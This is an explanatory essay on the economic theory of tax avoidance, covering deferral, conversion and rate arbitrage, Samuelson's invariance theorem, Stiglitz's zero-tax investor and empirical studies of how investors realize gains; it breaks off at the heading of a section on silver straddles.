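# The economic theory of where tax avoidance opportunities come from

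## What makes a tax avoidable

Tax avoidance means lowering a tax bill by arranging one's affairs within the law, or at least arguably within it, whereas tax evasion means hiding facts. A shopkeeper evades tax by leaving cash sales off the return, but avoids it by buying equipment in December rather than January to bring the deduction forward. HMRC's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019), a policy paper from the British tax authority, defines avoidance more narrowly as bending the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. Under that definition, a saver who uses a relief as legislators intended is not avoiding tax. The wider definition is more useful for economics because the same features of a tax can produce both intended and unintended savings.

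Much of the economic theory goes back to work by the economist Joseph Stiglitz in 1983 and 1985. He argued that most tax shelters (investments that pay off largely by cutting the tax on other income) exploit three features of an income tax: taxpayers can defer payment, similar kinds of income are taxed at different rates, and different people face different rates. He also described four ways an investor might avoid all tax on capital income.

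### Income and the moment of tax

A marginal rate is the rate on a person's last dollar of income, so it determines how much tax a deduction saves. In the United States for 2026, a single person pays 10 percent on the first $12,400 of taxable income, 12 percent from there to $50,400 and 22 percent from there to $105,700 (The Tax Adviser, *Annual inflation adjustments announced for tax year 2026*). Someone with $60,000 of taxable income owes $7,912, about 13 percent of it, but an extra $100 deduction saves $22. The same deduction saves $37 for a single person with more than $640,600, where the top rate of 37 percent begins (Slack-Jorgensen 2025, *IRS Releases 2026 Inflation Adjustments and Tax Brackets*).

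An asset's tax cost, which American lawyers call its basis, is the amount the owner subtracts from the sale price to find the taxable gain. It begins as the purchase price and falls as the owner claims depreciation, the yearly deduction for wear and ageing. A deduction taken today therefore increases the taxable gain when the asset is sold later. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to a sale of oil properties in 1927 (the decision is on OpenJurist).

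Under the realization rule, a gain or loss counts for tax only when the owner sells or exchanges the asset. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded in a 1929 opinion (carried in Tax Notes) that income tax laws "do not profess to embody perfect economic theory". The Supreme Court had held in *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920) that an unrealized gain was not income at all for constitutional purposes. The tax lawyer Shaviro calls that opinion murky and incoherent in *The Rise, Fall, and Survival of the Haig-Simon Income Definition* (2025). Speck argues in *The Realization Rule as a Legal Standard* that *Moore v. United States* (2024) sets the stage for future courts to find a realization requirement in the Constitution.

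Economists use a broader measure called economic income, or Haig-Simons income after the economists Robert Haig and Henry Simons. It is what a person consumes in a year plus the change in the value of what they own. Someone who earns $80,000, spends $70,000 of it, saves the rest, and holds shares that rise by $15,000 has consumed $70,000 and gained $25,000 in wealth, so their economic income is $95,000. A tax that follows the realization rule applies only to the $80,000. Shaviro recounts that American tax experts for decades treated Simons's 1938 definition as the answer to almost every tax policy question. They no longer do, but it is still a standard benchmark, and it makes mismatches easy to spot. A mismatch is a point where the tax rules treat economically equivalent positions, periods or people differently.

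### Three sources of avoidance

Deferral means paying tax on income after the income accrues, which lowers the tax's present value. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Background on Tax Shelters* (1983), a congressional staff pamphlet, gives the example of an investor taxed at 50 percent, then the top rate. The investor deducts $2,000 in year one and reports $2,000 of matching income in year two, so tax falls by $1,000 in the first year and rises by $1,000 in the second. In effect, the Treasury has lent the investor $1,000 for a year without interest. A bank loan of the same amount would have cost $150 in interest at the prevailing rate of 15 percent.

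Ordinary farming could create such a timing gap. *Tax Shelters and Passive Losses after the Tax Reform Act of 1986* (Samwick 1996) describes a cattle-feeding shelter from November 1979. The investor bought a steer for $520, spent $252 on fattening it and locked in a sale price of $797 for the following April. The real profit was $25, but the investor's tax returns showed a loss of $252 in 1979 and income of $277 in 1980.

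Conversion means turning highly taxed income into a type taxed at a lower rate. In 1983 the top US rate was 50 percent on ordinary income and 20 percent on capital gains. Suppose an investor buys a building for $100,000, deducts $1,000 of depreciation from a salary, and then sells the building for the same price. The deduction saves $500 in tax. It also reduces the building's cost for tax purposes to $99,000, so the sale produces a taxable gain of $1,000 and a tax of $200. Ignoring rent, the investor has made nothing on the building before tax but is $300 ahead after tax. Unlike deferral, conversion would work even if the interest rate were zero.

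Arbitrage across taxpayers means moving income to someone with a low tax rate, or deductions to someone with a high one, and sharing the saving. Suppose a woman with a 37 percent rate gives her brother, whose rate is 12 percent, bonds that pay $1,000 a year. The yearly tax on the interest drops from $370 to $120, so together they keep $250 more. A $1,000 deduction is worth $120 to him and $370 to her, so if the law let him sell it to her, both would gain at any price in between.

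The Joint Committee on Taxation instead listed leverage, the use of borrowed money, as its third item. Suppose an investor uses $10,000 of savings and a $90,000 loan to buy an asset that yields a $30,000 tax loss in its first year. At a 50 percent tax rate, the investor saves $15,000 in tax, more than the savings put in. Leverage was essential to the tax shelter business, and according to Samwick's analysis a depreciable asset rarely works as a shelter without it. But borrowing only multiplies a mismatch that already exists, which in this example comes from the early deduction.

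Not every tax shelter is an abuse. Joseph Cordes and Harvey Galper distinguished pure arbitrage shelters from activities that legislators favour on purpose, and Stiglitz adopted the distinction in his 1985 paper. Congress deliberately allowed fast deductions for drilling costs and research, and an investor who takes them has financed a well or a laboratory. In a pure arbitrage, the investor's positions cancel out, leaving only the tax saving.

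*The tax arbitrage act of 2018* (Shaviro, 2017) describes the standard example, the *Knetsch* case of 1960. Knetsch borrowed $4 million from an insurance company at 3.5 percent and invested it with the same company at 2.5 percent. Each year he deducted $140,000 of interest, left $100,000 of growth in his annuity unreported, and paid the company the $40,000 difference. Ignoring the later tax on the annuity, the trade is profitable for anyone with a marginal tax rate above about 29 percent, because the deduction then saves more than $40,000 in tax. The Supreme Court disallowed the deduction. "Arbitrage" here refers to the offsetting positions, and it needs only one taxpayer, since Knetsch was exploiting the deferral of tax on the annuity's growth.

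The line is less clear in practice than in these two examples. Someone who borrows to buy shares that pay no dividend can deduct the interest each year while the gain goes untaxed. Shaviro counts this as tax arbitrage, even though the investor takes a real market risk. Taxpayers can also use a relief that Congress enacted for drillers as one half of a trade that nobody in Congress had in mind.

### A tax with nothing to exploit

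In 1964 the economist Paul Samuelson identified conditions under which income tax gives nobody a reason to trade assets. The tax must fall on income as it accrues, with a deduction for true economic depreciation, which is the fall in an asset's value over the year. Interest must be taxable for lenders and deductible for borrowers. An asset is then worth the same to owners in every tax bracket, a result known as Samuelson's invariance theorem.

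For example, a machine will produce $110 in cash at the end of year one and $121 at the end of year two, after which it is worthless. The interest rate is 10 percent. Without tax, the machine is worth 110/1.1 + 121/1.21 = $200. A year later, with only the $121 to come, it is worth $110. Economic depreciation is therefore $90 in the first year and $110 in the second, which leaves income of $20 and then $11. Each year's income is 10 percent of the machine's value at the start of that year.

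An owner with a 50 percent tax rate pays $10 in tax the first year and $5.50 the second, and keeps $100 and then $115.50. That owner would keep only half of the 10 percent interest from a bank, so the right discount rate is 5 percent. The present value is 100/1.05 + 115.5/1.1025, which is again $200, because the tax takes the same share of the machine's income as it does of the bank interest.

| Owner's tax rate | Cash kept, year 1 | Cash kept, year 2 | After-tax interest rate | Value with economic depreciation | Value if the owner deducts all $200 in year 1 |
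|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $110.00 | $121.00 | 10% | $200.00 | $200.00 |
| 20% | $106.00 | $118.80 | 8% | $200.00 | $201.51 |
| 50% | $100.00 | $115.50 | 5% | $200.00 | $202.49 |

(The two columns of cash kept assume economic depreciation.)

For the general proof, let *V* be the asset's value at the start of a year, *r* the interest rate and *t* the owner's tax rate. Over the year, the owner earns *rV* in cash and change in value combined, and pays *trV* in tax on it. The owner therefore ends the year with *V* + (1 − *t*)*rV*. Discounting this at the after-tax interest rate means dividing by 1 + (1 − *t*)*r*, which gives *V* for any *t*. Benge and Fane (2006), in *Adjustment costs and the neutrality of income taxes*, prove that the result holds over any number of years, even if the tax rate changes from year to year.

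Under these conditions, the usual tax-avoidance trades gain nothing. A low-bracket owner has no reason to sell the machine to a high-bracket one, because both value it at $200. Borrowing the whole price does not help either. The owner pays $20 in interest in the first year, uses the rest of that year's cash to repay $90 of the loan, and pays $11 in interest in the second year. These deductions exactly equal the machine's income, so the tax is zero in both years. Owners cannot defer tax, because gains are taxed as they accumulate, and they cannot convert income from capital into a kind taxed at a lower rate, because each owner pays a single rate on all of it.

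The last column of the table violates one condition by letting the owner deduct the full $200 at the end of year one, against other income if necessary. The machine produces the same cash as before, but it is now worth more to people in high tax brackets than to anyone else. An investor with a 50 percent tax rate who borrows the full $200 gains $2.49 in present value, and can repeat the purchase for as long as lenders and sellers are willing.

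One kind of avoidance remains possible even under Samuelson's assumptions. The woman who gave her brother the bonds made a gift, not a trade at market value, and the gift still lowers the family's tax unless the two of them face the same rate.

The theorem does not imply that an income tax leaves saving unchanged. Benge and Fane point out that such a tax can raise the pre-tax interest rate, which discourages investment, and lower the after-tax rate, which discourages saving. The theorem also depends on how depreciation is measured. *A note on the taxation of capital income and economic rents* (Bond and Devereux 1995) shows that invariance fails if owners deduct the change in an asset's replacement cost instead of the change in its economic value. More fundamentally, *The Johansson-Samuelson Theorem in General Equilibrium* (Menoncin and Panteghini 2008) shows that Samuelson's depreciation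 rule generally no longer keeps asset values unchanged once interest rates and asset prices respond to the tax. This is a serious problem for the claim that an income tax is harmless to investment, but it matters less for avoidance, because a person planning a shelter takes prices and interest rates as given.

### Why real taxes fall short, and how lawmakers respond

No country taxes income in quite this way, mostly for defensible reasons. Listed shares have a price every day, but a family firm or a painting may go decades without one. For assets whose price is visible only at sale, Benge and Fane think the best workable substitute is an older proposal to tax the gain at sale and add interest for the years of delay. The authorities would have to assume that the value had grown at a steady rate, and the charge would be wrong whenever it had not. A farmer whose land rises in value by $100,000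 in a year may also lack the cash to pay tax on the gain. Legislatures also want to encourage some activities, and many want the rich to pay higher rates, as Simons did. These choices may be good policy, but each can create a mismatch.

The mismatches can cost the government a lot of revenue. *Do We Collect Any Revenue from Taxing Capital Income?* used US tax data for 1983 to estimate the effect of closing some of them. Taxing only real interest, meaning interest above inflation, would have raised revenue by $25.5 billion, mainly at the expense of people in the highest brackets. Exempting income from financial assets and taxing the cash flow from real capital instead would have raised it by $17.4 billion.

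Lawmakers can respond to a mismatch with a patch, which denies the tax result of a specified transaction but leaves the mismatch in place, or with a repair, which changes the tax base or rates to remove or narrow it. Congress used a patch in 1976 when it limited the deductions of investor syndicates for prepaid cattle feed but let working farmers keep their special rules. The at-risk rule of the same year was also a patch. It stopped investors from deducting losses larger than the money they stood to lose. The rule covered four activities at first, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, and Congress had to extend it in 1978 to almost everything except real estate.

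The Tax Reform Act of 1986 included both a patch and repairs. The patch barred investors from using losses on businesses they did not help run to offset salaries and other outside income. The repairs cut the top rate from 50 to 28 percent, ended the special exclusion for capital gains and slowed the depreciation of real estate. Public sales of limited partnerships, the usual vehicle for shelters, fell from $13.1 billion in 1986 to $2.6 billion in 1992. Many observers credited the loss rule, but Samwick argued that the changes to the tax base did more where a shelter also depended on conversion, because the loss rule affected only deferral.

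Outlawing a particular transaction may also disallow honest business losses, while removing the mismatch it exploits may take away a relief that voters want. Each shelter has to be examined separately to determine whether removing the mismatch stopped the avoidance more effectively than outlawing the transaction.

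## Stiglitz's investor who pays no tax on capital income

Samuelson's conditions describe an income tax that offers no opportunities for avoidance. Stiglitz (1983), in *Some Aspects of the Taxation of Capital Gains*, instead took the American income tax roughly as it stood and worked out what a rational investor would do in a market without frictions. (A friction is any cost or risk outside the tax rules that hinders avoidance, such as a fee, a credit limit or exposure to market prices.) He found that the investor would pay no tax on capital income or wages.

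His 1985 paper derived the three sources of avoidance from such trades and then considered the other party to each trade, who also files a tax return. Once both parties are counted, many of the savings depend on a difference between their tax rates.

### What the investor needs

The 1983 argument rests on three assumptions about markets. First, investors can borrow and lend as much as they like at the same safe interest rate. Second, they can sell short without restriction and receive the full sale price at once. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later to return to the lender. Third, trading costs nothing.

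Stiglitz also lists six features of the tax system:

- Gains on assets that the owner still holds at death escape income tax. American law achieves this through step-up at death, which resets an inherited asset's tax cost to its market value.
- Nothing restricts wash sales, in which an investor sells an asset at a loss and buys it straight back.
- Investors can deduct capital losses of any size from wages and other ordinary income.
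- They can deduct all the interest they pay.
- Capital gains bear a lower rate than ordinary income.
- Long-term gains, on assets held for more than a year, bear a lower rate than short-term gains.

No single method needs all six. American law did restrict wash sales, loss deductions and interest deductions, and Stiglitz dealt with those restrictions after setting out the methods.

### Four ways to pay nothing

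Postponement is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. An investor earns a wage of $100,000 and knows that the price of a share will move by 10 percent over the year, but not in which direction. The investor buys $1 million of the shares and sells another $1 million of them short. The short sale pays for the purchase, so the position requires no money up front. It also carries no risk, because any gain on one half offsets an equal loss on the other.

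If the price rises and the purchased shares are worth $1.1 million, buying back the borrowed ones costs the same. In December the investor closes the short position at a loss of $100,000, deducts the loss from the wage and owes no tax for the year. A new short sale raises the $1.1 million needed to close the old one and restores the hedge. The $100,000 gain on the purchased shares stays unrealized. If the price falls instead, the investor sells the purchased shares at a loss of $100,000, buys them back, and leaves the profitable short position open.

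The size of the position is the wage divided by the smallest price move the investor can count on. With a move of 1 percent instead of 10, each side would have to be $10 million. In the second year the investor adds a new pair of positions at current prices, because the old ones contain a gain and might no longer produce a large enough loss. After 30 years on the same wage, the investor has deducted $3 million in losses and holds $3 million in unrealized gains, which escape tax at death. Consumption and bequests are the same as they would have been without a tax. Stiglitz revised the old adage to "You can avoid either taxes or death, but not both" for the case where the law did tax gains at death. Even then, the investor would benefit from postponing the tax.

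Immediate realization relies on conversion. The investor takes losses while they are short-term and gains as soon as they become long-term. Suppose the investor holds the same $1 million positions, the price rises, and the 1983 top rates apply, which were 50 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term gains. The investor closes the short position at a loss just before the year is up, saving $50,000 of tax on the wage. A day or so later, the purchased shares qualify as long-term. The investor sells them and owes $20,000 on the gain, leaving a profit of $30,000. Slightly larger positions the next year produce an extra $40,000 of losses, enough to cancel the $20,000 tax.

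Avoiding tax through indebtedness requires no hedge. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the investor borrows $1 million and buys an asset that is certain to rise by 10 percent a year. Deducting the $100,000 of interest reduces the investor's taxable wage to zero, while the asset's growth goes untaxed until the investor sells it, or permanently if the investor keeps it until death. The investor pays the interest by borrowing more against the growth. Few assets are certain to rise, but Stiglitz showed how to construct one. The investor buys a share and a put option, which is the right to sell the share at a fixed price, and sells a call option, which gives someone else the right to buy it at the same price. Whatever happens to the share price, the package ends up worth the fixed price, and its return counts as a capital gain.

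The loss roll-over also starts with equal long and short positions. In late December the investor closes the losing half and deducts the $100,000 loss from a wage of $100,000. In early January the investor closes the winning half, which adds $100,000 to the new year's income. That year's losses must cover both this gain and the new year's wage, a total of $200,000, and the next year's must cover $300,000. By the thirtieth year, sheltering the wage requires long and short positions of $30 million each. Investors used straddles in commodity futures for this purpose.

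| Method | Source of the saving | What it needs besides a hedge and free use of losses | What obstructs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | Deferral, then step-up at death | Nothing | Limits on short sales and on losses |
| Immediate realization | Conversion | A lower rate on long-term gains | Limits on losses |
| Indebtedness | Deferral or conversion | Deductible interest and an asset with a safe gain (no hedge needed) | Limits on borrowing |
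| Loss roll-over | Deferral | Nothing | Ever larger short sales, limits on losses |

### Why the restrictions would not hold

The wash-sale rule denies a tax deduction for the loss when someone sells a security and promptly buys back the same one. In a perfect market, an investor can easily avoid the rule by holding one asset and selling short another that moves in step with it, then swapping the two. Stiglitz noted a common view that 25 shares picked at random closely track the whole market, so two such baskets would work as the two assets. He also noted that a stricter rule would be hard to administer, because the authorities would have to analyse statistically how each person's securities move together.

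Exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share, have since made this easy. Dambra, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Exchange-Traded Funds and the Wash Sale Loophole*, found that when a nearly identical fund comes to market, the existing fund issues more shares and trades more heavily, particularly after prices have fallen. Highly correlated funds now make up more than a quarter of the assets that tax-sensitive institutions manage. The evidence on individual swaps is less exact. According to Accounting Today's *IRS silence allows investors to exploit ETF loophole, study finds*, the researchers used quarterly holdings and a set of trading records, and acknowledged that some apparent swaps could be coincidental and that others could be missed because they happened between quarterly reports. Still, the pattern is what Stiglitz's argument predicts. To prevent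 these swaps, the wash sale rule would need to cover investments with the same risk, not just the same security.

The limit on losses seems a bigger obstacle, because an investor can deduct only $3,000 of net capital losses a year from ordinary income and must carry the rest forward. Stiglitz argued that if this limit mattered, most investors would reach it, and he listed several ways to turn a capital loss into an ordinary deduction. One is to sell a share short at $100 just before it pays a $5 dividend. The short seller must pay the $5 to the share's lender and can deduct it from wages. The share then drops to $95, giving the short seller a $5 capital gain, which offsets $5 of capital loss that could not otherwise be used. Congress had restricted several such methods in 1981. Even if the limit stopped investors from reducing the tax on their wages, they could still use hedged losses to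 cancel every taxable gain and pay no tax on capital income.

In one of Stiglitz's examples, lawmakers addressed a tax avoidance opportunity by changing how income is measured. A zero-coupon bond pays no interest until it matures, when it pays a lump sum. Until 1982, American tax law spread the total interest evenly over the bond's life. At 10 percent, a 20-year bond promising $1,000 sells for about $149, so the true interest in the first year is about $15, but the issuer could deduct about $43. A company could issue the bond, put the $149 into an ordinary bond paying 10 percent, and report a tax loss of $28 on a position that earned nothing. Deducting compound interest instead eliminates this loss, at least while interest rates stay constant. Lawmakers could make the change without defining which bond issues were abusive.

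The government collects a great deal of tax on capital income, although this argument implies that rational investors should pay none. Stiglitz offered three explanations: most people are not rational and well-informed investors, capital markets are imperfect, or his model leaves out tax rules that matter. He thought there was some truth in each but suspected that market imperfections, especially limits on borrowing and short selling, were crucial. He thought investors would need only a little more cleverness to get around the missing rules, far less than finance theory routinely assumes. If investors were rational and brokers competitive, fees for arranging these trades should also have been much lower than they were.

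Later theory has largely dropped the assumption that investors can deduct losses without limit. *Optimal investment under capital gains taxes* (2026) treats it as more realistic for losses only to offset gains, with no refund from the state. That change alone removes most of the investor's ability to shelter wages from tax, but the investor can still choose when to realize gains.

In Stiglitz's model, investors who cannot borrow freely should still often sell winning shares early. For example, at the top 1983 tax rates, an investor whose share has risen from $100 to $110 pays $2 in tax by selling it once the gain is long-term and buying it back. If the price then falls to $100 within a year, the investor can sell at a short-term loss of $10, which saves $5 in tax. If the price does not fall, the tax on the eventual sale is $2 lower than it would have been. At a zero interest rate, the early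 sale therefore gains $3 if the price falls and costs nothing if it doesn't. At a positive interest rate, the investor loses interest by paying the tax early. This loss grows with the gain on the share, so above some critical price the investor does better to hold on.

Stiglitz concluded from his perfect-market case that a tax everyone can avoid distorts nothing. Auerbach (1992) qualified this in *On the Design and Reform of Capital Gains Taxation*, noting that hedging may leave an investor's real decisions almost unchanged, but the government loses revenue and may have to replace it with revenue from other taxes that do distort decisions.

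### The other party's tax return

An interest payment that a borrower deducts is taxable income to the lender. If both face a 50 percent rate, a $1,000 payment saves the borrower $500 in tax and costs the lender $500, so the Treasury's revenue does not change. The 1985 paper develops this point. In Stiglitz's example of indebtedness, the investor uses borrowed money to hold a lightly taxed asset, but somebody would have held that asset anyway and received its tax treatment. With the lender's tax included, the trade creates a joint gain only if it moves the asset, or the deduction, to the person for whom it saves more tax.

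Gold provides his example. Person A has a low tax rate, *tA*, and person B a high one, *tB*. B borrows from A to buy gold that A would otherwise hold. Gold rises by a fraction *g* a year, and the law taxes 40 percent of a long-term gain, as it did in 1983. By holding the gold A would keep *g*(1 − 0.4*tA*) per dollar, and by lending at interest rate *r* A keeps *r*(1 − *tA*). A is therefore no worse off as a lender if

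*r* = *g*(1 − 0.4*tA*)/(1 − *tA*).

B keeps *g*(1 − 0.4*tB*) from the gold and pays *r*(1 − *tB*) in interest after the deduction. Substituting for *r* leaves B with a profit per dollar of

0.6*g*(*tB* − *tA*)/(1 − *tA*).

Suppose gold rises by 10 percent, and the tax rates are 20 percent for A and 50 percent for B. A charges B 11.5 percent interest and keeps 9.2 cents per dollar after tax, the same as from holding gold. B keeps 8 cents of the gold's rise after tax, pays 5.75 cents in interest after the deduction, and makes a profit of 2.25 cents, which is exactly what the Treasury loses. If A and B had the same tax rate, whatever it was, the profit would be zero, even though the law would still tax gold more lightly than interest.

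This logic does not fully apply to hedged share positions. When an investor realizes a loss on a short sale and leaves the matching gain unrealized, both belong to the same person, so nobody else has to report income that year to balance the deduction. The investor benefits by postponing tax, and a second example can be used to compare this benefit with the benefit from differences in tax rates.

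A owns an asset that cost $1 and has gained *g*, and has agreed to sell it to B. The two consider completing the sale a year later at the same price, and the asset yields nothing in the meantime. Write *a* and *b* for the interest rates that A and B earn after tax. Delay lets B keep 1 + *g* for another year and earn *b*(1 + *g*) on it. A has to wait for the proceeds, which after tax are 1 + *g*(1 − *tA*), and forgoes *a* on that sum. Their joint gain is

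*b*(1 + *g*) − *a*(1 + *g*(1 − *tA*)) = (*b* − *a*)(1 + *g*(1 − *tA*)) + *tA*·*g*·*b*.

The term with (*b* − *a*) depends on the two people having different tax rates. The final term is a year's interest on the tax bill that A has put off, and it remains when the rates are equal.

Suppose the asset cost $100,000 and is worth $150,000, and the interest rate is 10 percent. This time the seller has the higher tax rate, 50 percent against the buyer's 20, so the seller earns 5 percent after tax and the buyer earns 8. Delaying the sale makes them $5,750 better off together, with $3,750 coming from the difference in rates and $2,000 from postponing the tax. If both had a 50 percent rate, the benefit of delay would fall to $1,250. If the seller had the 20 percent rate and the buyer the 50 percent rate, delay would make them $3,700 worse off, so they would complete the sale at once.

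### Would flatter rates stop it?

Stiglitz inferred from examples like these that much of the return to avoidance comes from differences in tax rates, so a flatter schedule would remove much of the incentive. He considered postponement on its own minor because he put real interest rates below 0.75 percent. The gold trade supports his point about rate differences very well, but his argument about postponement is weaker.

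In the delayed sale, the relative importance of the rate difference and postponement depends on the size of the gain, not on the level of interest rates. The after-tax rates *a* and *b* are both proportional to the market rate, so cutting that rate from 10 percent to 0.75 percent reduces the $3,750 and the $2,000 in the same proportion. A larger gain makes postponement relatively more important. For an asset that cost $100,000 and is now worth $500,000, the rate difference contributes $9,000 and postponement $16,000. With these tax rates, postponement contributes more once the gain exceeds 120 percent of the cost, as it easily does for founders' shares and family land.

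A tax bill fixed in dollars should also be discounted at the full market interest rate rather than the real rate, because inflation erodes the bill while the taxpayer waits. The investor in the Joint Committee's example saved $150 by putting off $1,000 of tax, but would have saved only $7.50 at a rate of 0.75 percent. Delay also often lasts far longer than a year. Putting off a tax bill for 20 years cuts its present value by 14 percent at a rate of 0.75 percent and by 62 percent at 5 percent, and an owner who holds the asset until death never pays the tax.

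A flat schedule removes arbitrage across taxpayers only if it applies to everyone who can lend, and pension funds and charities generally pay no income tax. If every taxpayer faced a 28 percent rate and borrowed from such a lender, the gold formula would still give a profit of 1.68 cents per dollar, not so far below the 2.25 cents available between people taxed at 20 and 50 percent.

Taxing gains in full each year would work better in this example. The 0.6 in the formula is the share of a long-term gain that the law leaves untaxed. Full annual taxation would reduce that share to zero and eliminate the profit for any pair of tax rates. Lawmakers can therefore stop the gold trade by taxing everyone at the same rate or by taxing gold and interest the same way. The delayed sale, however, remains profitable under equal rates until the law taxes the gain as it accrues or charges interest on the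 delay.

### When no prices can settle the market

Differences in tax rates are a problem for the theory as well as for the Treasury, because they can leave no bond price that rules out unlimited gains. Suppose an ordinary bond pays 10 percent and an equally safe bond pays tax-exempt interest. An investor with a 50 percent tax rate can borrow at an after-tax cost of 5 percent, so if the exempt bond yields more than that, the investor can gain without limit by borrowing to buy it. An investor with a 20 percent rate keeps 8 percent from the ordinary bond, so if the exempt bond yields less than that, this investor can gain without limit by selling it short and buying ordinary bonds. The exempt yield would have to be at most 5 percent to prevent the first trade and at least 8 percent to prevent the second, which is impossible.

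Schaefer (1982), in *Taxes and security market equilibrium*, studied the problem in a one-period model without uncertainty. Basak and Croitoru (1999) explain in *Nonlinear Taxation, Tax Arbitrage and Equilibrium Asset Prices* that he found people in different tax brackets can reach an equilibrium only in an imperfect capital market, unless the tax rules meet neutrality conditions that real tax rules do not meet. To get an equilibrium, Schaefer ruled out short sales, and he noted that taxing short positions differently from long ones would also be enough.

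A progressive tax schedule may solve the problem by itself. Deductions move the high-bracket borrower into lower brackets, while interest income moves the low-bracket lender into higher ones. If their marginal rates meet, neither gains from another dollar of trade. Dammon and Green (1987), in *Tax Arbitrage and the Existence of Equilibrium Prices for Financial Assets*, showed that in a market that allows short sales, prices without tax arbitrage exist if some configuration of marginal rates on investors' schedules rules out infinite gains. But investors who trade until their rates meet should all have the same marginal rate, and in reality they do not.

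Other work relies on limits to trading. Snyder (1985) found that when dividends and capital gains are taxed differently, someone can generally make unlimited profits at any prices. Equilibrium is restored if no investor may owe more in dividends on short sales than they receive on the shares they own. In *Taxation, Portfolio Choice and Debt-Equity Ratios* (1980), constraints on investors and firms split the market by tax rate under certain conditions, with one group holding shares and the other debt. Dybvig and Ross (1986) showed in *Tax Clienteles and Asset Pricing* that if such a split leaves no investor willing to trade a little more of every asset, a single linear pricing rule no longer covers the whole market.

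Basak and Croitoru let taxable income depend nonlinearly on dividends, for example when one side of a position is taxed more heavily than the other is relieved, and obtained an equilibrium in which tax rates still differ. Their two investors end up sharing assets so that the total tax is as low as it can be for a given division of risk. Neither intends this, and one of them may even pay more tax than necessary because a favourable price makes up for it. The market therefore does some of what Stiglitz's cooperating pair do deliberately. Buyers also lose part of the tax saving because they bid up the price of a favoured asset and so accept a lower return before tax, which economists call an implicit tax.

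A model without equilibrium prices leaves out whatever stops tax arbitrage in practice, so these results do not suggest that markets are about to collapse under it. Most of the remedies above are frictions or rules that act like frictions. Basak and Croitoru also cite a more basic limit, due to Jones and Milne, which is that a government cannot pay unlimited refunds and investors know it. All this agrees with Stiglitz's 1983 guess about where to look for the reason people still pay tax.

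### What investors do

The borrowing method implies that investors should deduct as much interest as the law allows. Feenberg (1980) tested a closely related prediction in *Does the Investment Interest Limitation Explain the Existence of Dividends*. The economists Merton Miller and Myron Scholes had proposed that shareholders could cancel the tax on dividends by borrowing to invest in annuities and similar sheltered assets. American law capped the deduction for non-mortgage interest at investment income plus $10,000. An investor at the cap would welcome dividends, since each extra dollar of dividends allowed another dollar of interest to be deducted.

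Feenberg used a Treasury sample of 155,000 returns for 1977, keeping half of those with incomes above $200,000 and a tenth of the rest. He counted taxpayers as constrained if they were at the cap or within $1,000 of it. These taxpayers received about 2.5 percent of all dividends, and less than 15 percent of the dividends in every income class. Stiglitz took this as a hint that investors had easy ways around the cap or equally good alternatives. But individuals paid more than $8 billion in tax on $26 billion of dividends, so the simpler explanation that few people were trying to avoid the tax is more likely.

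Hedged losses would also show up on tax returns, because a perfect planner would report at least $3,000 of net capital losses every year. The economist James Poterba found in a 1987 study that only about 10 percent of investors were at this limit in 1982. Auerbach, Burman and Siegel (1997), in *Capital Gains Taxation and Tax Avoidance*, followed about 13,000 filers from 1985 to 1994, with details of every capital transaction they reported. More than half of the filers had long-run incomes above $200,000, so the sample was well suited to detecting any avoidance.

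The share of investors at the limit was 5 percent in 1985 and peaked at 16 percent in 1990. Among people with more than $50 million in wealth, it rose from 8 percent in 1985 to between 27 and 34 percent in 1990–94. Investors who had ever traded options or sold short were more than twice as likely as others to be at the limit, and the share of them at the limit stayed near 20 percent through the 1990–91 recession, which suggests planning more than bad luck. But nearly half of those at the limit left it after one year, and about two-thirds left within two. A gain that uses up losses this year leaves fewer losses for the next, so a short stay at the limit saves little tax. Auerbach and colleagues estimated that the average effective rate on realized long-term gains was at most 3 percentage points below the statutory rate in every bracket.

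The study is unlikely to have missed many near-perfect planners, such as someone with $1 million of gains and $995,000 of losses. Only 1 percent of taxpayers with gains or losses sheltered between 90 and 100 percent of their gains, while two-thirds sheltered less than 10 percent. A more serious limitation is that the effective rate covers only realized gains, and an investor who follows the postponement method successfully has few of those to report.

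More investors reached the loss limit after the 1986 Act flattened the rate schedule, which is weak evidence against Stiglitz's view of flat rates. It is weak because the Act also raised the tax on long-term gains, and falls in share and property prices created genuine losses. Seyhun and Skinner (1994), in *How Do Taxes Affect Investors' Stock Market Realizations*, also used a panel of tax returns. They found that relatively few investors trade to reduce tax and that this trading has little effect on share prices.

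Kancherla and Tazhitdinova, in *Understanding Capital Gains Responses to Taxes Using Transaction-Level Data*, examined all taxable sales that American brokers reported to the tax authority from 2011 to 2019. Holding an asset for more than a year, until at least day 366, cuts the tax rate on a gain by 10 to 20 percentage points. Yet investors realized nearly 40 percent of gains too early to qualify, many of them within weeks or days of the threshold. Some sold on day 364 or 365, apparently having miscounted. About 60 percent of losses were short-term, so investors did tend to realize losses earlier than gains, as they would under the theory, but only modestly.

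Kancherla and Tazhitdinova found that later returns did not justify selling early for fear of a price fall, and that borrowing was so cheap that only a large and extremely urgent need for cash would have justified it. They attribute the pattern to fixed trading habits. In a typical year about 35 percent of investors made only short-term sales, and a 2018 cut in tax rates on short-term gains barely changed the mix. So lack of planning deserves more weight than Stiglitz gave it when he ranked it below market imperfections, at least for ordinary investors with brokerage accounts.

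They calculated from the pattern of holding periods that the unrealized gains on shares and funds that investors eventually sell amount to only about $323 billion, or 2.15 times a normal year's realized gains. Household surveys imply far larger unrealized gains. The difference suggests that owners never sell many of their appreciated assets and leave them to heirs or charities instead. Successful avoiders might be among these owners, who appear in none of the tests of when people sell.

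Germany abolished its tax break for longer holding periods, and Buhlmann, Doerrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *How do taxes affect the trading behavior of private investors*, used daily records of individual portfolios from before and after the reform. Sales had spiked around the date when gains qualified for the break, and the spikes disappeared after the reform. Kancherla and Tazhitdinova conclude that the United States would also collect more revenue by taxing short-term and long-term gains alike, because so few investors respond to the difference. Taxing them alike would end the immediate realization method but would not affect gains that owners never realize.

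## Hedged losses: from commodity straddles to long-short funds

Stiglitz's loss roll-over was already a business when he described it. Anderson (1986), in *Report on the Proposed and Temporary Regulations under Section 1092*, recalls that more and more taxpayers tried it in the 1970s with commodity straddles, which are pairs of futures contracts whose gains and losses nearly cancel out. In 1981 Congress responded with a repair for futures traded on regulated exchanges and a patch for most other hedged positions, so the straddle is a good test of the two approaches.

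### A silver straddle

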